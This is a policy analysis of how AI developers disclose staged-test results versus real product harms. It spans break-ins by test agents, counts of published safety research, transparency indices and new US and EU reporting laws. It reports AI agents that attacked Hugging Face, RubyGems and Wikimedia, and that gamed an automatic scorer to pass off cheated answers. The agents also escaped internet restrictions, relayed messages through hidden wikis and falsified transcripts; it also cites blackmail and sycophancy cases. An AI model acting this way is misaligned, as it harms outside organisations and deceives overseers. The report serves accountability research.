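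In July, OpenAI said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. The review by Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. It also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make answers obtained by cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's companion post includes much of the same evidence but still lists the search for answers as a main reason for the attack.

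The terms of the review limited what it could establish. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove any non-public information from the report except the terms themselves. The reviewers' private report contained more than a hundred extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they assessed, though only on a small scale.

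The review excluded OpenAI's own investigation, which is the most important exclusion for judging openness. The reviewers didn't examine who at the company knew what in May and June, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before it came out. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the missed warnings. The account is more believable because it is unflattering, but it may be incomplete.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls in the drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Disclosing this was honest, and it shows the weakness of any review that depends on the goodwill of the company being reviewed.

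### Anthropic, Meta and Google compared

Anthropic's report is shorter than OpenAI's but includes the number of test runs reviewed. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found break-ins in six, or about one in 23,500. The British institute found unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. These figures don't conflict, because Anthropic counted only successful intrusions, while the institute also counted intrusion attempts that failed, gave its agents internet access on purpose, and used only two challenges.

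Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that it was probably inside a real company's systems. The model reached several hundred rows of that company's data. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, but that description fits Opus 4.7 much less well than it fits the model that stopped. Anthropic blamed both itself and Irregular for the faulty setup, promised to release one transcript, and said it was discussing a review with METR.

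Meta said in its statement that Irregular's mistake caused the break-in, but did not give the date, the victim or the extent of the damage. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called the statement brief and vague. Meta promised a "full retrospective" in a comment to Fortune, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Google told a newspaper a few facts about each intrusion and why it had not mentioned them before.

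### Incidents that outsiders found

OpenAI was candid about Hugging Face, but the public learned of three other cases involving its agents from outside the company. In September independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks passing messages through disused public wikis. Three of those researchers then revealed that agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records and in October reported unauthorised edits and heavy traffic from OpenAI's agents, also dating from May.

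The number of affected organisations also grew. In late July OpenAI said its review was turning up "a small number of cases" in which models had used other people's exposed credentials. Associated Press' *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that on 25 September the company disclosed that agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways. By the start of October it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). The October total covers a wider range of conduct, so it doesn't prove the July statement false, but that statement would have given readers little idea of the scale.

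California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported only 27. The figures are untested in court, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. Some of the unreported ones may have been trivial, but OpenAI decided which to publish, and outsiders can't check how it chose.

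On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further unexpected activity by its agents but did not name the websites involved. The New York Times learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The department did not process any of them.

METR has separately documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with the right to run the models and examine their training data. OpenAI took a partial step towards this in November, when it announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo and two other groups access to experimental models and monitoring systems. According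 to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Apollo may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material.

### What the incidents cost

OpenAI stopped all work on the research model behind the attack on 25 July. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI said the response had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a sum. Anthropic also halted some training temporarily, according to *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

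OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after an agent evaded its internet restrictions on 20 September. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its main source of income. Inc. Russia also mentions reports that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was delayed, but OpenAI hadn't linked that delay to the incidents.

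The agents' behaviour caused most of these setbacks, not the decision to report it. A developer that discovered the same fault and told nobody would still have needed to stop and repair its systems. Disclosure probably made it harder to cut the repairs short, but that is difficult to measure.

The lawsuit is a more direct result of the break-ins becoming known. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, and his complaint draws on what the company told investigators. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. For 80 violations, that would total $400,000, which is tiny for OpenAI, although a court might count the violations differently. An order restricting how the company tests its models could hurt it far more. The Federal Trade Commission has also been investigating AI developers.

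OpenAI replied that every large developer faces these risks and that the suit singles out one company. It has a point about incentives, because rivals may conclude that publishing a detailed report will attract a prosecutor's attention. But OpenAI also had the most serious known attack and the longest list of incidents, so its candour alone doesn't explain the suit. The complaint also challenges OpenAI's account of its repairs. In August the company said staff should pause any activity that triggered the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. California alleges that OpenAI detected the problem within minutes during the escape on 20 September, but the run continued for another two hours.

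Evidence of lost customers is weaker. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that the incidents had eroded trust in the leading models and that buyers were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers. He expected this to cause the developers business problems, but his forecast is not evidence that customers have cancelled contracts.

### Tests, not products

The break-ins harmed real organisations, but the agents responsible were mostly under test or in training, and no customer was using them. Even the commercial models involved, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. Developers often switch safeguards off to measure how dangerous a model can be.

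This let the developers admit the harm while defending their products. Anthropic said the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. OpenAI said ChatGPT's normal setup could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. Both claims may well be true, but they come from the companies selling the models, and the METR and Redwood review didn't set out to check OpenAI's claim.

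The incidents are therefore good evidence that some developers will report that their models did real harm to outsiders, even when reporting it invites lawsuits and delays future products. They are much weaker evidence that developers would report harm to customers, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to tell customers that a model had harmed them while working as advertised, or withdraw a product that was already earning money.

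## What counts of published research show

The blackmail study, the GPT-4o update and the break-ins are famous cases and may not be typical of what developers publish. Several teams have tried to get a more representative picture by counting research papers, the evaluations that accompany new models, or the kinds of information companies disclose. Critics rely most on the study by Strauss and colleagues, who found that only about 4 percent of leading companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk topics in deployment.

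### How the papers were counted

The study covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers found most of the papers by searching OpenAlex, an open database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "GPT". OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so they also collected papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

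To pick out research on safety and reliability, Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "testing", which roughly halved the dataset. They then used one of OpenAI's language models to remove papers that didn't belong, which left 1,178. They also used a language model to assign each paper to one of eight categories, such as alignment or privacy and security. They don't report checking the labels against human judgment.

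The 4 percent figure comes from a separate keyword search of all the papers, including those unrelated to safety. The researchers chose keywords for eight high-risk topics. For example, a paper counted as "behavioural" if its title or abstract contained a word such as "sycophancy", "persuasion", "addictive" or "reward-hacking" (exploiting flaws in how a model's performance is scored).

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so the study divided the credit among them. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half a paper. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. Another table in the study, labeled "All Generative AI", gives lower totals of 1,272 and 3,140. Those appear to leave out the safety papers, because adding the 255 company and 438 university safety papers gives exactly the higher totals.

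### The gap depends on the topic

The table shows each topic's share of all the papers from companies and from universities.

| Topic | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
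| Behavioural | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Commercial uses | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Strauss and colleagues give totals of 67 company papers (4.4 percent) and 217 university papers (6.1 percent). The rows add up to slightly more, probably because some papers match two topics.

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference between companies and universities. The remaining topics make up about 3.5 percent of company papers and 3.2 percent of university papers. Several of the universities run hospitals, which may explain some of their larger share of papers on medicine.

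Companies gave accuracy, the topic that includes hallucinations, twice the share of their research that universities did. This doesn't fit the simple explanation that companies protect revenue by avoiding every subject that might put customers off, since invented answers are among the most obvious defects in their products. Companies may study accuracy because a more accurate model is easier to sell. If so, commercial interest encourages research on some product faults and discourages it on others, depending on whether fixing them improves sales.

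Behavioural research is the best test of the critics' concern, because a flattering chatbot may keep users coming back. If companies had published on it at the same rate as universities, they would have produced about seven papers instead of six. Universities don't sell chatbot subscriptions, so revenue alone can't explain why both groups published so little. But their reasons may differ, since university researchers can't see production data, while companies have the data and may prefer not to write about it.

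The few company papers on behaviour received 581 citations, or about 97 each, compared with about 12 for each university paper. In an appendix, Strauss and colleagues pick out three papers on sycophancy and credit all three to Anthropic. One, from 2023, found that people and preference models can rate a convincingly written flattering answer above a correct one. OpenAI could therefore have read about the danger in a competitor's published research well before it updated GPT-4o.

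The study's most striking result is that none of the behavioural papers covered addiction or the forming of relationships with chatbots, but this may not be quite right. In March 2025, the last month the count covers, OpenAI and MIT released studies of emotional use that measured dependence directly. Either these weren't in the dataset or the search missed them. The search terms didn't include "loneliness", "dependence", "companionship" or "suicide".

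### What 4 percent is a share of

The AI Disclosures Project misdescribed its own study's result when it wrote in its summary that 96 percent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before a product reaches the market. The 96 percent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, five-sixths of which weren't about safety, so it includes papers on topics such as making a model run faster.

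A fairer denominator would be the 255 company papers on safety and reliability. The study gives the proportion of papers on each topic that counted as safety research, for companies and universities combined. If the same proportions hold for companies alone, about 32 of the 255 dealt with a high-risk topic. That is roughly 12 percent, which is small but three times the published share. Some of the remaining safety papers also appear to cover problems after deployment. Two language models used in the study classified 15 to 35 percent of the papers on testing and evaluation as dealing substantively with such problems.

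The corporate total is also weak evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies at the centre of the debate, because it mainly reflects research at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the 1,527 papers and Microsoft for 369, while OpenAI and Anthropic together have 126, or about 8 percent. Even if all of Anthropic's papers had been about sycophancy, or none had, the corporate share would have changed by only a few percentage points.

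### What the study can't measure

Excluding system cards probably makes companies seem less attentive to product faults than they are. But it also removes findings from constructed scenarios, such as GPT-4 deceiving a TaskRabbit worker, so it doesn't clearly bias the comparison in either direction.

A bigger difficulty is that the study compares research done before and after deployment, while the publication asymmetry concerns invented scenarios and harm to users. These distinctions overlap only partly. The study counts several papers on sycophancy as alignment research, and therefore as pre-deployment research, even though users encounter sycophancy every day. Most alignment research also doesn't involve blackmail or sabotage, since the category includes work on making models helpful. Strauss and colleagues found research on the safety of AI agents "notably absent" too. So the count supports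 the claim that companies published little on product harms, but it doesn't show that they published a lot of frightening scenarios.

Counts of published papers also leave out research that a company kept to itself. Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that DeepMind was slowing its releases to keep a competitive edge. But several universities also published less, so some of the fall may reflect changes in the field or delays in the database.

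A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared in *IEEE Access* in 2026. Its abstract gives the same numbers of papers and the same end date of March 2025, so it doesn't appear to add new data. Strauss and colleagues now describe the 1,178 papers as being about "risk and reliability", and they say in the abstract that commercial pressures and concern about existential risk have displaced attention to deployment. That is a stronger causal claim than the earlier version made, and the count can't establish it, because a paper's title and abstract don't show why a company approved the research.

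Nobody appears to have repeated the count for the period since March 2025, which includes nearly all the cases that made the debate prominent. A new count could differ noticeably. Between March 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published at least four studies of emotional use or sycophancy in real conversations, including the disempowerment paper. In the previous five years, all five companies together had published the equivalent of six papers on behavioural topics. But the companies may also have published more research of every kind, so the share of papers on behavioural topics could have risen much less than their number.

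### Evaluations released with new models

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) included the system cards that the Strauss study left out. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, up to the third quarter of 2025, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

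The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A score of 0 meant no mention, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to interpret the results properly. Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77, while those by outsiders averaged 2.64.

How the researchers collected their material probably exaggerates this difference. They found outside papers by searching for evaluations of these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so nearly every one covered a subject in some detail. But a developer's report received a zero for each subject it left out. The developers' low score is still informative by itself, since it means that a typical report contained less than a vague mention of a typical subject.

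Reports accompanying companies' models averaged 0.56, the same as those from non-profit organisations. Universities scored somewhat higher and government bodies lower. Among the large companies, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Anthropic scored zero on environmental costs and 0.11 on privacy, although its reports on dangerous behaviour have given it a reputation for candour.

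Reporting on environmental impact has clearly declined. The average score was at least 2 in mid-2022 and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in reporting on bias, but that decline is less certain. The average score for bias was 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but recovered to 1.09 in the third, when the sample included only 11 models.

Unusually, the study asked people who work for developers why they leave things out. In one of its ten anonymous interviews, an employee of a for-profit developer said of environmental impacts that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they are more direct evidence of them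 than a count of papers.

Concern for reputation can also encourage reporting. Developers reported on sensitive content more consistently than on any other subject, and interviewees said that companies test for it intensively because toxic output would embarrass them. This may be because a company can train a model not to produce slurs and then publish a good score, whereas publishing an honest figure for electricity use offers no similar benefit to its reputation.

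Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, but few publish results on responsible AI benchmarks. It also cites a count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The 55 percent increase may partly reflect wider use of AI and closer press coverage, so it doesn't show that products became less safe.

Neither of these sources settles the argument about chatbots. Reuel and colleagues chose to assess models apart from any particular use, and their seven subjects don't include sycophancy or emotional reliance. They also left out joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and Apollo because those dealt with other kinds of risk, so their scores can't show whether developers describe dangers such as sabotage in more detail than bias.

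### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the count closest to the critics' descriptive claim. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company could disclose. It found that companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, and that they are most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use.

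This matches the publication asymmetry fairly well, because staged tests are easier to find than information about real use. But companies also withhold information that has little to do with injured users. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, according to the results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They have competitive reasons to keep those facts private, and the same habit of secrecy may explain some of the missing information about use.

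The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. The two averages aren't fully comparable because Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators and added companies. Most of the companies that appeared in both editions also lost points. Anthropic lost 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Anthropic didn't prepare its own report in 2025, so the researchers collected its information themselves, and companies assessed that way tend to score lower.

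The three most open companies, led by IBM with 95 points, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may demand documentation before they buy, so commercial pressure may sometimes favour disclosure. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 points each.

### Grades for current harms and future risks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and it grades present harms separately from future risks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave evidence on nine companies to seven experts, who assigned grades from A to F in six areas. The table includes earlier grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

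| Company | Current harms, Dec 2025 | Current harms, July 2026 | Existential safety, Dec 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C- | C | D | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | F | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | C- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | C- | F | F | D |
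| xAI | F | F | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D+ | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | F | D- |

No company got a better grade on existential safety than on current harms. This does not refute the critics, who think that developers care more about distant dangers than about their customers, because the grades measure how companies handle the risks, not how much they publish about them. Companies also face a much harder standard on existential safety, where they are graded on whether they have credible plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.

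The grades for current harms aren't good evidence of harm to users either. They depend heavily on standard benchmarks, in which researchers give a model prepared questions. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this probably understates the extent of harm, and says benchmarks miss chatbot-related psychosis, self-harm and wrongful deaths, among other things. To address this, the 2026 edition added an indicator for serious incidents and how companies responded to them. It also added one for military use. Because of these additions, the changes since December can't safely be read as a trend.

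A company can earn credit in this index for publishing alarming warnings, because one of the ten indicators for information sharing measures whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and communicate them to others. Another covers reporting serious incidents to governments. None measures whether the company publishes estimates of how common delusion, dependence or suicidal distress are among its users, so OpenAI's weekly estimates fall outside all ten, even though they are among the most useful disclosures any developer has made about its customers.

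## What developers are legally required to report

No law required Anthropic to publish its blackmail result in May 2025, or OpenAI to publish its estimates of distress among ChatGPT users that October. Both disclosures are therefore evidence of what the companies were willing to tell people. A compulsory report is much weaker evidence of this, because a company has to file it even if it would rather not. Since January 2026, when California's law on the most powerful models took effect, more of what developers report has been compulsory. The new duties mostly concern catastrophes and rarely cover harm to ordinary users.

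### Reports on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

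Developers must tell the state about any "critical safety incident", which means one of the following:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or tampering with them
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour

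The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, use the same definition. The European Union's AI Act has its own.

| Law | In force | Who receives incident reports | Deadline | What others learn about incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Anonymised annual report to lawmakers from 2027 |
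| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Anonymised annual report to lawmakers from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Anonymised annual report to lawmakers from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No routine publication |

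In all three states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. All three exempt incident reports from public records requests. California's lawmakers argued that publishing the reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep a weakness secret until someone has fixed it, but the exemption has no end date.

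When a large developer releases one of its most powerful models, SB 53 requires it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can publish this information in a system card, so part of the card is now compulsory. However, the developer writes the framework for these assessments and has to publish only a summary, so a card that includes failure rates and embarrassing transcripts still goes beyond the legal minimum.

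SB 53 partly made existing practices mandatory. According to the law's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. An analysis published by the California Legislature says that late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement to publicly disclose assessments of models that developers use internally. Developers instead send the state confidential summaries of those assessments, normally every three months.

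New York's law is stricter about timing. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the 72 hours can start when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The new office can also write rules that require further reporting or publication after an incident, so the public may eventually learn more than the statute guarantees.

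Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year, provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and its pay can't depend on the result. But the audit covers only the developer's duties on catastrophic risk, so a company could pass even if its chatbot was harming vulnerable users.

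The EU covers more kinds of harm. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to people's health that an AI system contributed to, even indirectly. The EU's code of practice, which companies can choose to sign to show that they comply, sets the deadlines. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health. Meta refused to sign the code but is still legally required to report serious incidents.

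### Reports on companion chatbots

California deals with emotional harm in a separate law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243. Operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must publish details of it. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post this data online, whereas incident reports under SB 53 are not public.

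It isn't clear whether the law covers ChatGPT. An analysis published by the California Legislature contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini with apps marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.ai. But the statute's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, including whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Many people already use ChatGPT that way. The exemptions for customer service and productivity apply only to bots used solely for those purposes.

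An earlier version of the bill would have produced much better evidence. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The second number would have been a direct count of one way the product can do harm. Operators would also have had to undergo regular outside audits and publish a summary of the findings, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law requires none of this. Operators must still use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but they cannot include the measurements in the annual report, which may contain only the referral count and descriptions of procedures.

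The referral count could easily mislead people. Suppose 10,000 users of each of two chatbots express suicidal thoughts once in a year. The first chatbot refers 9,000 of them to a crisis line and the second refers 2,000. Readers of the published counts would think the second had far fewer users in distress, when it had actually failed to refer 8,000 of them.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, but it does not require regular reports. In the EU, revised product liability rules apply to software sold from 9 December 2026. They let courts order companies to disclose evidence to people who claim an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. This could reveal internal records, but only after someone sues.

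### Two cases under the same rules

The table shows which duties two hypothetical cases would trigger once the New York and Illinois laws are in force. In the first, a developer releases an update that makes its chatbot more flattering, after which several users with delusions get worse and two go to hospital. In the second, a model that the same developer is testing disables its monitoring software and hides this from the researchers, but harms nobody.

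| Duty | Flattering update | Evasion in a test designed to provoke it | Evasion in a test of something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report to a state | No | No | Yes, if it materially increases catastrophic risk |
| Public summary when the model is released | No | Yes, if the test is part of the catastrophic risk assessment | Yes, if the assessment covers it |
| SB 243 annual report | Crisis referrals only, if the chatbot counts as a companion | No | No |
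| EU incident report | Yes, once the developer knows its model was involved in serious harm | No | Only if it causes a serious breach or other serious harm |

The flattering update wouldn't count as a catastrophe under the state laws even if it put thousands of people in hospital, because their injuries would come from separate conversations and flattery isn't one of the dangerous acts the laws list. A lawyer might call the update a loss of control, since the developer never intended the flattery, but that would be a very broad reading of the phrase.

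The EU rule covers the two people in hospital. But the reporting deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a company that doesn't search conversations for signs of psychological distress may never learn this. OpenAI reportedly didn't search for such signs in early 2025.

The second case depends heavily on the purpose of the test. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception is sensible, since without it a developer would have to file an incident report whenever such a test succeeded. The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. It happened during a test of hacking skill, so the exemption might not apply. Without death or injury, though, the duty to report would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

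American state law therefore creates some of the asymmetry in what developers publish. A model's evasion in a staged test can lead to a compulsory public summary, while an update that harms customers usually leads to no public report. An alarming test result in a 2026 system card is weaker evidence of a developer's candour than one was in 2025, because the law may now require its disclosure. The worse mental health scores that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 are stronger evidence, because none of these laws required OpenAI to publish them.

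### Federal inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand information that no reporting law covers. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots, and how they test and monitor the chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The commission used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to give their answers only to the commission, which can't publish their trade secrets in any study that follows.

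OpenAI published its weekly estimates about six weeks after the order. By then the parents of Adam Raine had sued the company, California had just enacted SB 243, and 44 attorneys general had written to AI executives about harm to young people. No law required OpenAI to publish the estimates, but it was under pressure when it did, so they are weaker evidence of its preferences than they would have been a year earlier.

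In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which would mean that the disclosure didn't prompt it.

### Proposals for regular public figures

Drug companies have much broader duties after a product goes on sale. In the United States, a company that learns of a serious and unexpected reaction to its drug must report it to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. The agency publishes data from these reports without patients' names. Under its rules, a report isn't an admission that the drug caused the harm, which removes one reason not to file. The reports can't show how common a reaction is, because many cases go unreported and the database doesn't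 record how many people took the drug. A chatbot developer could better estimate how common a harm is, since it knows how many people use its product and can search the conversations it keeps.

In a brief for Georgetown Law (2025), two former chief technologists of federal agencies and a former head of consumer protection at the FTC proposed something similar for chatbots. They called for public logs of incidents, statistics on complaints about sycophancy, and audits that government agencies could review. Like Steven Adler, they criticised OpenAI for publishing a single snapshot. They added that it had chosen the measures itself and hadn't explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse. They want safety data in real time, but quarterly figures would probably be more useful for rare events, because daily numbers would fluctuate by chance.

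Georgetown Law also wants companies to notify users who received harmful flattery. This would help people who had acted on bad advice. But a company would have to identify the affected users from their private conversations, and a message from the chatbot's maker could easily become part of a user's delusion of being watched.

Privacy is a weak objection to publishing rates. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published some without exposing anyone, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 bars personal information from its annual reports. Privacy is a much stronger objection to releasing transcripts, because people tell chatbots far more than they type into a search engine, and even search records can identify them. After AOL published search records from about 650,000 users in 2006 with the names removed, reporters soon identified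 one of them from her searches.

Researchers can sometimes work without the transcripts. An outside team could write the instructions for a classifier, or reuse those in Anthropic's disempowerment paper, and have the developer run it on a random sample of conversations and share only the counts. A few independent people would still have to read some real conversations, under strict controls, to check that the developer had sampled fairly and that the classifier worked. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by letting approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines.

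Liability is harder to deal with. Plaintiffs could use regularly published figures to help prove that a company knew about a problem. If the legal protection that Strauss and his co-authors propose were too broad, it could stop injured users from relying on the best evidence of what happened to them. A narrower rule, like the one for medicines, would let a company publish a rate without admitting that its product caused the harm.

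A company that has to report a problem only after discovering it has a reason not to look. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring developers to measure specified harms on a schedule, as the earlier version of SB 243 would have done for suicidal thoughts.

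## Does protecting revenue explain the difference?

Developers made most of the disclosures in this debate before any law required them, or on subjects that the new laws don't cover. They therefore had a choice, and critics think revenue guided it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Developers report constructed-scenario findings more openly than product harms.
2. Constructed-scenario findings threaten current revenue less.
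3. No other difference between the two kinds of finding explains the gap in openness.
4. An alarming paper about an invented scenario is therefore weak evidence that a developer's research is free of industry capture.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the third premise. A disclosure that costs a company almost nothing is weak evidence of the company's independence, whatever its reasons for staying silent on other subjects. Critics need the third premise only if they also accuse companies of hiding product harms to protect sales.

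### How the cases compare

The table applies the six questions about openness to five of the main cases.

| | Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 (constructed) | Flattery by GPT-4o (product) | Distress among ChatGPT users (product) | Disempowerment by Claude (product) | Hugging Face break-in (real, during a test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who spoke first?** | Anthropic | Users | Families and reporters | Anthropic and academic co-authors | Hugging Face |
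| **How long after discovery?** | Discovery date not given | 7 days from full release to full account | Unclear; 2 months after the Raine lawsuit | Within 2 months of the week studied | 1 day after OpenAI identified its agents; 24 after a June alert |
| **Rates?** | Share of staged runs | None | Share of users in distress, but not of bad replies | Share of conversations | Number of agents involved |
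| **Can outsiders check?** | Yes, with published code | No; OpenAI withdrew the model | No | Partly; grading instructions are public | Partly; METR and Redwood saw transcripts |
| **Version and decision?** | Both | Both | Updated model named | No model singled out | Commercial model named; work on the prototype stopped |
| **Measurement repeated?** | Yes | Release tests promised | Not for users as a whole | One-year trend, not updated since | No regular count |

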